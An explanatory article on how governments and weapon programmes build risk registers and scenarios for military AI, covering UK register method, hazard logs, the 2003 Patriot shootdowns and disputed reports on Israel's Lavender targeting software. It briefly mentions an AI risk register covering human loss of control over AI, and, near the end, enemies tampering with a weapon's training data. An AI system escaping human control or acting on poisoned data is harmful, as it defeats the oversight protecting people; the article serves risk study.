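# Risk registers and scenario planning for military AI and autonomous weapons

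## What risk registers are and where military AI comes in

A risk register is a list of possible harmful events, each with a description, a likelihood, an impact and an owner (the department or body that has to assess the risk and plan for it). Governments use registers to decide which emergencies to prepare for. The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version of it, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, gives a total of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. They include floods, a pandemic, a national power cut and a conventional attack on the UK mainland.

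Scenario planning accompanies the register. For each risk, planners describe one concrete version of the event, then work out what hospitals, police forces or grid operators would need to cope with it.

Military AI means all military uses of artificial intelligence, from weapons that pick their own targets to software that schedules supplies. Some of these systems have been in service for decades, but the worst events experts fear from them have never happened. Several of those events would start inside another country's armed forces, where a civil planner can see very little.

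### Risk as three questions

Much of modern risk assessment rests on a definition by two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? An analyst answers by filling in a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

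R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose a navy lists three accidents in which a ship's automatic gun fires at the wrong object. In this invented example, there is a 5% chance of an accident that kills one person, a 1% chance of one that kills ten, and a 0.1% chance of one that kills a hundred. If at most one of these accidents can happen, the navy can add the probabilities, starting with the deadliest, to get a 0.1% chance of at least a hundred deaths, a 1.1% chance of at least ten, and a 6.1% chance of at least one. A plot of these totals against the number of deaths looks like a staircase, which Kaplan and Garrick smooth into a "risk curve".

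The navy could also multiply each probability by its death toll and add up the results, which gives an average of 0.25 deaths. That average is correct, but it doesn't help someone decide how many hospital beds to keep free. Kaplan and Garrick reject the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and they prefer "probability and consequence". A register that scores likelihood and impact separately follows their advice.

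Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing on a liner carries only a small risk because the liner is a safeguard. Knowledge is a safeguard too. They describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was perfectly safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Risk in this sense depends on what the assessor knows, so two governments with different intelligence about the same foreign weapon can honestly record different risks.

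Kaplan and Garrick were more troubled by the objection that a list of scenarios is finite while the ways for things to go wrong are not, so a critic can always say that the danger lies in something the analysts failed to imagine. They had two replies. First, every alternative course of action has its own unimagined scenarios, so the objection cannot by itself favour one course over another. Second, analysts can add a last row, "other", and estimate its probability, since they always have the evidence that nothing in that row has happened yet. That evidence is surely worth a good deal for a gun with decades of service and very little for software that a force installed last year.

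British officials handle the same gap differently. They concede that no assessment will identify every risk, and they prepare for common consequences, the effects that many risks share, such as mass casualties or loss of power. For example, a field hospital is useful whatever caused the injuries.

### One entry, field by field

The Cabinet Office, the British government department that runs the register, has put individual entries online. The table below shows one from the 2023 edition, *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*.

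| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title and number | Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK, number 63 |
| Theme | Conflict and instability |
| Background | A state wrongly believes that an attack is imminent and launches a nuclear strike |
| Scenario | A limited nuclear conflict between two other states, with famine, dearer food in the UK, high migration and British nationals in need of help |
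| Impact | 5 out of 5 ("catastrophic"), with an error bar on each side |
| Likelihood | A point on a five-step scale that runs from under 0.2% to over 25%, again with error bars |
| Response capability | Staff who can monitor radiation, humanitarian assistance, border staff ready for more refugees |
| Recovery | Many years and large-scale investment in the affected areas |

Some entries have further fields. The Cabinet Office's entry on solar storms, *Severe space weather*, includes "key assumptions", which set out what the size of the impact depends on, and "variations", which cover milder and harsher versions of the event. The public entry on nuclear miscalculation doesn't name an owner, but the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that a department or other government organisation owns and assesses each risk.

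The background in this entry describes a false belief in one capital that missiles are coming. The scenario and all the response capabilities begin after the strike. That is sensible for a country that is not party to the conflict and must deal with refugees and food prices, but it means a planner could use the entry for years without asking what produced the false belief. Military AI is relevant to that question because software that interprets sensor data or advises commanders can help create or correct such a belief.

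### Why rare events need scenarios, and how a scenario differs from a forecast

Planners can estimate how often common events happen by counting past cases. An insurer with decades of claims for burst pipes, for example, doesn't need to imagine a typical one. Rare and severe events leave too few cases to count. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, faced this problem when it considered terrorist attacks on nuclear plants. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016), the committee's report, notes that only 26 of some 140,000 entries in the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks, referred to commercial nuclear facilities. Those 26 entries are too few and too varied to give a reliable attack rate for a particular kind of plant.

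The committee recommended the three questions even though it accepted that any list of attack scenarios would probably be incomplete and that the likelihoods would be subjective, with large uncertainties. It argued that analysts who write out scenarios, likelihoods and consequences expose their assumptions to challenge, and do so more rigorously than those who check a plant's defences against one fixed threat. This seems right, though it supports using scenarios more strongly than it supports any number attached to them.

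Plans also need detail. The British scenario for river flooding is a two-week event in a large urban area, after which people lose electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. A hospital manager can use this to work out how much generator fuel to store, which would be impossible if the scenario were only "serious flooding".

Solar storms show especially clearly why plans need to be detailed in advance. They have been on the British register since 2011, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). Forecasters can warn of a geomagnetic storm between 18 hours and four days ahead, but they can estimate its strength accurately only about half an hour before it arrives, which is too late to start writing a plan.

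A planner who writes a scenario claims only that an event is plausible and worth preparing for, whereas a forecaster claims that it will happen, or will happen with a given probability, and events can count against that claim. British planners use a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of a risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. The UK government said in 2025 that such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

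Each scenario in a risk register gets a likelihood score, which represents the forecast percentage chance that it will occur at least once within a set period. A reader can reject the score and still find the scenario worth planning for.

Planners who use a single scenario for long enough can also start to treat it as a forecast. In registers before 2023, British officials based the pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness because they assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other airborne diseases. Since Covid-19, the government has moved towards using several varied scenarios when it assesses a risk's impacts.

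Officials also change scenarios in less noticeable ways. The 2023 entry on nuclear miscalculation included famine and food prices, but the 2025 text drops both and adds possible tensions among diaspora communities in the UK. Planners may make such a change simply because they have chosen to prepare for something else, whereas a forecaster should explain to readers what had changed in the world.

### Three kinds of military system

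An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing cannon that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. The crew switches it on, and it detects, tracks and fires by itself, because an incoming missile arrives too fast for a person to decide whether to fire. Dozens of countries have used such guns for years, according to Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They place the guns on a spectrum of automation that goes back to Second World War torpedoes that steered themselves towards the sound of a ship.

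The definition depends on what people do after activation, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. It therefore covers both a cannon that follows simple radar rules and a drone with a trained image recogniser. This matters for a risk register because most of the newer weapons, unlike the older ones, have no service record.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used one called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan and schedule their logistics. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that this program alone had paid back thirty years of its investment in AI. Similar software can sort surveillance images and propose a list of targets. It differs from an autonomous weapon because a human makes the decision, but this difference matters less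 when the human has little time or information.

AI can also be used in nuclear warning and command, which includes the sensors and staff that detect an attack and the channels through which leaders receive advice and give orders. For example, a program might compare satellite and radar data, flag a possible missile launch and alert a duty officer. This is a decision-support system by the definition above, but it deserves separate treatment because a mistake could set off a nuclear war. Maas and colleagues also treated nuclear uses separately when they asked which military uses of AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They judged autonomous weapons unlikely to cause deaths on that scale in the near term, given production capacity and cost, and found a significantly higher potential for catastrophe where AI and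 nuclear weapons interact.

Their picture of what forces actually operate dates from 2023, so it needs more care. They expected most early uses to be fairly mundane, in logistics, training and predictive maintenance. They also expected adoption to be slow because procurement from private companies was awkward, AI performance was brittle and computing hardware was expensive. Some of those obstacles may have eased since, because AI has improved so quickly. By December 2025, Wan (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, treated AI as already deployed in the forces of nuclear-armed states. He argued that this deployment, along with other new capabilities, was changing how people understand both intended and unintended escalation (a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict).

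### Who does the planning, and in what order

Civil emergency planners are the most visible group doing this work. In Britain they work in the Cabinet Office, in the departments responsible for particular risks and in local bodies, including the 38 Local Resilience Forums in England that bring the emergency services together. They focus on what the population would suffer and what responders would need. They don't usually deal with technical questions such as how a foreign radar processor works.

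Armed forces assess their own weapons and have test data that civil planners lack. A weapon programme may keep a hazard log, which records how its system could cause unintended harm. Outsiders rarely see such records. The British Ministry of Defence has kept a risk register for its nuclear programme. The campaign group Nuclear Information Service (2018) reports that it requested access under the Freedom of Information Act in December 2009 and, after several appeals, received redacted sections in June 2012. The group then wrote its own assessment in a similar format, based on what outside observers could know.

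Advisory bodies study extreme risks but are not responsible for managing them. Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 required the Pentagon to have the National Academies examine how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. That work led to *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). Wan's chapter comes from an annual review by a similar body, the Global Challenges Foundation. Such bodies can trace a chain of events across borders and departments, but they cannot send ambulances or order a weapon back for testing.

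A register for military AI would draw on all of these people, and the order of their tasks matters. They first decide what the register covers and who owns each risk, because a hazard without an owner gets no plan. Next they list the hazards, choose which to keep, and write a scenario for each. They then estimate likelihood and score impact, which they can't do until the scenario defines the event they are assessing. British practice has followed this order. In guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments received the spreadsheet for likelihood and impact after the reasonable worst-case scenario had been agreed. Planners then place the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact, where they can compare it with floods and pandemics. Finally, they test the scenarios, for instance in war games, and prepare for the consequences the tests reveal.

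## Deciding what the register covers and who owns each risk

The UK Government's resilience action plan of July 2025 confirmed that every risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment is planned for by the department that leads on it. Hazards outside the assessment have no such guarantee, so officials make an important decision when they choose what to include, before they score any risk.

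The classified assessment and the National Risk Register cover acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. A separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers continuing problems that erode security, the economy or way of life. Military AI has features of both kinds of risk.

### The tests for entry

Departments keep longer lists of risks, which the Cabinet Office filters. Its tests appear in an undated UK Government method paper that the Covid-19 Inquiry later released. The paper describes an earlier version of the assessment, so officials may have changed the details since, but they still aimed to choose risks that represent many others for the 2025 register.

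To be included in the assessment, a risk had to be a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main British law on emergency planning, or pose a serious threat to national security. It also had to have a credible possibility of happening within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it. The harm had to be considerable and difficult to respond to. Officials also wanted each scenario to represent a type of risk, so that the assessment didn't include many events with nearly the same consequences.

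An accident can be harder to get into the register than an attack, even if it is more likely, because the likelihood test treats the two differently. Suppose one official proposes an entry on a hostile state sending autonomous drones against a British air base. Intelligence about that state's plans and factories could be enough to pass the test. Another official proposes an entry on a foreign warship's automatic gun accidentally shooting down an airliner full of British tourists. Nobody intends the accident, so she needs evidence of its probability, and a newly installed gun has few years of service from which to estimate it.

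Departments that wanted a new risk had to explain why and cite their sources. A cross-government steering group then asked whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry captured, whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would fall on the matrix. Risks that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review" for one or more of these reasons:

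- The impact would not be enough to challenge central government.
- The worst-case scenario had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years.
- The impact resembled that of another, more likely risk.
- The description was so specific that officials couldn't complete parts of the assessment.
- There was too little evidence to assess the risk.

The paper prints the 1 in 100,000 threshold as 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%. An official who used the printed percentage would include events up to a hundred times rarer than the intended threshold.

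Lack of evidence is the hardest obstacle for military AI. An event that officials know to be extremely unlikely can end up on the same list as one they know almost nothing about. The British tests have no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's row marked "other". The rule is defensible because departments have to justify their scores, and a guess about secret foreign software could take attention from a flood they understand well. But it also means that a force can make its weapons less likely to appear in another country's assessment by releasing less information about them.

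The rule about similar impacts suits planning for common consequences but makes less sense for prevention. A nuclear war started by a political crisis and one started by faulty warning software could cause the same famine, but only the second would be a reason to test the software.

Recent additions suggest that a risk is more likely to enter the register if something similar has already happened. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government attributes a new entry on "digital resilience failure" to lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, and another on cyber attacks against water infrastructure to reported attacks on that sector. Under the older method paper, new research was also grounds for proposing a risk, so a military AI hazard could be proposed before it caused a disaster.

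Officials may also loosen the criteria for including a risk in the register. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) announced a review of the assessment method. It also described a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that would compare the country's response capabilities with a broader range of scenarios. This approach could suit hazards whose probability nobody can estimate, because planners can check whether hospitals would cope without first agreeing on how likely the event is.

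### Two years, five years and longer

British officials now assess the chance of a non-malicious risk, such as an accident or a flood, over five years. They assess malicious risks over only two years because these can change much more quickly.

That reasoning supports frequent reassessment better than it supports a short horizon. If a hostile state is four years from fielding a new autonomous weapon, an attack with it falls outside the two-year window, even though Britain might need all four years to buy a defence. Officials now update the assessment continuously, so they could add the attack once it came closer, but by then Britain would have lost some of the time it might need to prepare.

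A House of Lords committee appointed in October 2020 raised similar worries about the horizon. It heard 85 witnesses, some of them on artificial intelligence, and read a restricted version of the national assessment. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee's report, concluded that the assessment failed to account for chronic or long-term risks and for risks that cascade into one another, and that it had a bias against events with low likelihood and high impact. Each of these criticisms bears on military AI, whose worst outcomes are rare, cross several systems and may take years to develop.

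In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a committee member quoted to the House evidence from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The same speaker complained that planning was inadequate for medium-term risks and for generational ones, such as climate change and artificial general intelligence.

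In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations, but rejected two. It promised only to consider the committee's proposal for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, partly because it didn't want to weaken the accountability of the departments that manage each risk. It was already reviewing its assessment method with help from several hundred people inside and outside government. The old method paper had used a two-year test for all risks. By the 2025 edition, officials had moved to five years for non-malicious risks, but Vallance's objection still applies to attacks.

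The 2020 register included chronic risks, but the 2023 edition dropped them to concentrate on emergencies, as Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* noted. The UK Government then covered them separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It lists 26 risks under seven themes, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" under technology and cyber security. It analyses 25 of them in full, because officials were still reviewing their work on the remaining one, end-to-end encryption.

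The analysts gathered evidence on the present state of each of these risks, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another. They didn't score the risks by likelihood and impact because, they argued, such scores work less well for problems that last for decades and affect whole systems. Under the older method, the owner of a chronic risk was asked to write a scenario in which the problem grew by a certain amount over a certain period, so that officials could compare it with a gas explosion or a cold spell. The new approach probably describes AI better, but ministers can't use it to rank AI against a flood.

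The same weapon can pose both kinds of risk, since the gradual spread of autonomous weapons among armed forces is chronic and a mistaken attack by one of them is acute. When a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, the security minister Dan Jarvis did not promise an entry. He replied that the government had treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register that covers national security and defence and includes loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

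A new duty in the 2026 guide could reconnect the two processes. At every update, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The owner of the entry on nuclear miscalculation would have to ask whether AI in warning systems makes a false alarm more or less likely, and whether it leaves leaders less time to correct one. She should then revise the assessment to reflect any effect she has evidence for.

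This duty is useful, but it applies only to people who already own a risk. If the register has no acute entry for, say, two autonomous fleets that start shooting at each other, nobody has to examine how AI would contribute to that event. Owners also have 25 other chronic risks to consider. The guide's example is cyber attack, where AI can automate the work and lower the skill an attacker needs. These effects are far easier to document than anything inside a foreign command post.

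### Whose harm counts, and who may read about it

A national register is meant to protect its own country. The older method paper measured harm to people mainly by deaths and injuries in the UK and among British nationals abroad, and it said that a risk with zeros in several impact categories was unlikely to qualify. If a foreign army's autonomous weapons killed two thousand civilians in a distant war, the event would score very low under that method unless British people were among the dead or the war disrupted trade and energy supplies. The 2026 method also includes damage to the international order, so officials have some way to record such an event.

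The entry on nuclear miscalculation met this test because the effects would reach Britain. A government can reasonably prepare first for harm to its own population, but this test excludes most of the worldwide harm from military AI.

Officials must also decide what to publish. The Lords committee accepted that some secrecy was necessary but found "an unacceptable and unnecessary level of secrecy" in the system, which it thought was partly due to fear of criticism. Local councils, volunteer groups, businesses and the Local Resilience Forums struggled to get information they needed for their own plans.

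The committee seems to have won much of this argument. In the January 2023 debate, the government promised more detail in the next public register and reported that outsiders had challenged the new classified assessment (Parallel Parliament). The Cabinet Office (2023) described the register, published that August, as the first edition to match the structure and content of the classified version. It said it had withheld highly sensitive information in only a few cases, for national security or commercial reasons.

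The 2026 guide states, in its passage on conflict and global instability, that the register neither publishes nor individually lists some highly sensitive areas. These omissions matter more for weapons than for weather. Nobody outside government can tell whether the classified assessment already has an entry on military AI. Officials would have good reason to withhold an entry that described a weakness in Britain's warning systems, but they could still publish the consequences, which are what civil planners need, and leave out the cause.

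### Which department owns it

The Cabinet Office assigns each risk to a lead government department, which must watch for new dangers in its field, assess the risk and make sure plans exist. The lead is usually the department that makes policy in that area. Ownership can change as an emergency develops. In the list that accompanied the 2023 register, for example, the environment department leads the response to floods in England and the housing department leads the recovery.

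That list, the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), shows how scattered responsibility for a military AI disaster could be. If warning software misread a satellite image and led one foreign state to launch a nuclear strike on another, the energy department would assess radiation reaching Britain, the Foreign Office would help British nationals overseas, and the environment department would handle the clean-up in England. The Ministry of Defence leads on releases from defence nuclear sites. It also shares the lead on malicious attacks against space services with the technology department, which keeps the AI risk register. Each of these departments deals with a consequence or a related technology, but none has an obvious duty to study how the foreign software fails. One may have that duty in secret, because the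 list omits a small number of risk types on national security grounds.

The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted the government to replace lead departments with the Cabinet Office in emergencies that affect the whole country. Ministers kept lead departments, saying they have the expertise and contacts, but made the Cabinet Office a joint leader for such risks. *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (Markson, 2025) reports that if nobody knows who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on a choice and coordinates the response until someone has the job. This rule is sensible for the first hours of a crisis, but it can't make up for years in which nobody assessed the risk.

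Solar storms illustrate how a risk with a register entry and several part-owners can still lack a coordinated plan. On the 2023 list, the Met Office (the national weather service) identified and assessed the risk, while three departments prepared for its effects on satellites, aviation and electricity. The National Audit Office found in 2026 that the centre of government did not fully understand how each sector planned to respond, and that officials had done little to test the plans through exercises. The technology department has since taken over coordination, about fifteen years after the risk was first registered, and the auditors regarded this as an opportunity to close the gaps. Military AI could have the same problem, since it has more potential part-owners than solar storms do.

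British departments assess the risks they own, so outside challenge is important. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the 2025 plan, explains that panels of technical and scientific experts, each led by an independent chair, review the assessments. These panels can correct a weak estimate but are less able to identify a missing risk that nobody has submitted to them.

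### How three other countries organise the task

The United States has the widest remit of the countries considered here. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence authorisation act, concerns events that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. It covers nuclear war, pandemics, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinate the assessment of these risks, which must consider the next 30 years. The assessment could include a risk from autonomous weapons even if it had no precedent and caused no American casualties. But the act requires a new report only every ten years, which is very slow for AI.

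In the Netherlands, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security oversees the assessment, but a network of research institutes and government agencies carries out the analysis. The 2022 assessment judged each scenario by the damage to six national security interests, including the international legal order. The analysts do not have to run the policies they assess. For military AI, this is an advantage over the British arrangement, in which a defence ministry could end up judging weapons it wants to buy.

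The Swiss government gives the work to its Federal Office for Civil Protection, which is part of the defence department. The office publishes a broad catalogue of hazards and selects some for in-depth analysis, 44 in the 2020 edition. Each selected hazard has a public dossier with scenarios at three levels of intensity. Readers can see what the office left out by comparing the selection with the catalogue, whereas Britain kept its list of "risks under review" internal.

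### The weapon programme's own record

Engineers keep a different kind of register, called a hazard log, for a single system. It lists each hazard, what the team has done about it, and who has accepted the remaining risk.

American programmes follow the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event that kills or injures people, damages property or harms the environment. A team identifies the hazards, rates the severity and probability of each mishap, reduces the risk, checks that the changes worked, and asks someone with enough authority to accept the remaining risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one has to go to the senior acquisition official of the army, navy or air force.

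An invented entry for a ship's automatic gun shows what such a log contains:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tracking software can mistake a friendly helicopter for a missile |
| Mishap | The gun fires at the helicopter and kills its crew |
| Initial risk | High |
| Measures | A no-fire zone around the flight deck, and a second sensor that must agree before the gun fires |
| Verification | Forty test flights without a false target |
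| Remaining risk | Medium, accepted by the programme manager |
| Status | Open until the next software update passes the same test |

The owner of this entry can redesign the gun, which no civil planner can do. The log also describes causes far more precisely than a national register does. However, the method is harder to apply to software. According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to estimate and can't be derived from past data. Engineers therefore classify software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment and how severe a mishap could be. Software that acts with no chance for a person to intervene needs the most rigorous analysis and testing.

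Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding, under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The officials look for evidence that the weapon will work as intended against an adversary who tries to interfere with it, and that its designers have reduced the chance of unintended attacks. The directive exempts several types of weapon from this review, including those that crews supervise and use to defend their own ship against sudden attacks. Most guns of the kind in the table would fall under that exemption. Weapons that find and rank targets but leave the selection to an operator are also exempt.

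The British equivalent for AI, the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), is broader because it applies to AI across the ministry, not just to weapons. It therefore covers a program that recommends targets, even though a person decides whether to fire. The policy directs teams to manage ethical as well as technical risks, and it makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their parts of the organisation.

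### Hazards that fall between the two

Several of the most serious military AI hazards are missing from both hazard logs, which each cover a single system, and national registers, which cover only harm to people at home.

| Event | Weapon programme's records | British national register |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at a friendly helicopter | Logged as a mishap | Probably too small to enter |
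| A hostile state attacks a British base with autonomous drones | Outside the log of British weapons | Fits the entries on conventional attack |
| Two states' autonomous vessels react to each other and a skirmish spreads | Possibly no entry, since each vessel may have worked as designed | The resulting conflict, if it harms British interests |
| Targeting software leads a foreign force to kill many civilians | At most an entry in that force's own records | Little measurable harm in the UK |
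| Foreign warning software reports a missile attack that isn't happening | At most an entry in a secret foreign log | A scenario that begins with the nuclear strike |

The clash between vessels is the clearest case. Engineers on each side can show that their own vessel follows its rules, but the danger comes from how the two sets of rules interact, and neither team can test against the other's software. Civil planners would see an armed conflict that affects shipping and energy prices, and they could prepare for those effects without anyone having examined how the shooting started.

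Severity scales add to the problem. The top category in the American standard, "catastrophic", begins at one death or ten million dollars of damage. It would cover both a mishap that kills a helicopter crew and one that starts a war between nuclear powers, and the same programme could treat the two in much the same way. The scale suits engineers who want to prevent every death, but it gives them no reason to pass the risk of starting a war to war planners.

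The Ministry of Defence could at least send the Cabinet Office the entries from its own logs for risks whose consequences might spread beyond the weapon. For foreign systems, British officials would have to rely on intelligence, allies and whatever the foreign government chooses to disclose.

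## Listing the hazards of autonomous weapons and military AI

To catch hazards such as a clash between two autonomous vessels, a planner needs a longer initial list than a weapon programme or a national register would keep. Each entry should trace the steps from cause to harm, give the best-documented event and record what people still dispute. It should also class the hazard as accidental, deliberate or mixed, because British officials assess accidents over a longer period than attacks.

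### Attacks on the wrong target

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, provides the clearest evidence of how an automated weapon can hit the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found a chain of failures:

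1. The Patriot's computer held a description of how anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, behave in flight. Its programmers had drawn on missiles from all over the world, so the description was very broad, and the Tornado fitted it when it began to descend.
2. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
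3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms. They fired.

If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

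The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves, so in this case the software worked as decision support. The Patriot can also run in an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with the system in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that it was one of the first American weapons to bring "lethal autonomy" into combat.

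The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down in April. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. Three sets of operators give little extra protection if they all rely on similar data.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined why Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq. Designers had made the Patriot's operation "largely automatic" to cope with a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with an error rate that would look excellent in testing, such as one fatal error per million observations, the system would shoot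 down two friendly aircraft in two million observations.

The friendly-fire rate also depends on the denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts it at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of eleven, while the rate per sortie is about 1 in 20,000. A register entry should state which rate it uses and mention that the Patriots intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

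Nobody disputes that the shootdowns were accidents, but investigators emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, stressed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board gave more weight to software, doctrine and training. These findings are compatible, but repairing transponders alone would leave the next Patriot crew just as ready to trust a wrong classification.

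### Targeting software and hasty approval

Decision-support software can cause wrong attacks even when a person approves every strike. The software suggests targets faster than analysts can examine them. Commanders want more strikes, and reviewers who find that most suggestions look right begin to check less. Some errors then get through, and strikes kill people who were never lawful targets, along with their families and neighbours. Psychologists call this readiness to accept a machine's output automation bias. Denise Garcia, a political scientist whose chapter appears in the same volume as Wan's, warns that this bias gets worse as systems get faster and harder to understand.

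The most serious allegations of this kind concern Gaza. In April 2024, Israel's +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of software called Lavender. As *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises their claims, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from photographs, phone data and social connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

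The training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. If so, the software could have learned to treat the habits of rescue workers as signs of militancy.

In passages quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 mistakes. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. These estimates depend entirely on the officers' figures, which Meyer could not verify.

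The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) says that an analyst must examine each potential target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also says that a name in the database can never be the only basis for an attack, and that the IDF's tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

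The dispute is partly about whether Lavender scored people, which is a factual question. Much of the rest could be a difference between rules and practice, since an army can require independent examination while tired officers spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a suggestion would help settle the dispute, but the IDF's statement includes neither figure.

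Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military had already acknowledged doing so with another system, Habsora or "the Gospel", which suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and that the military claimed the Gospel helped it find enemies quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* described data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, some of which seemed to come from a tool for projecting civilian harm from attacks.

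Even if every allegation were true, software would not explain the whole death toll. The officers also said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often used unguided bombs against homes. The IDF disputes these claims too. A planner should therefore class this hazard as mixed, because the attack is deliberate, the misidentification is accidental, and commanders choose how much checking to require and how many bystander deaths to accept.

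### Jamming, deception and corrupted data

An enemy can also cause the error on purpose. Jamming drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals it uses to navigate. Spoofing replaces those signals with false ones, so the drone miscalculates its position. An enemy may also disguise an object so that an image recogniser misidentifies it, or tamper with the training data months before the weapon reaches the battlefield.

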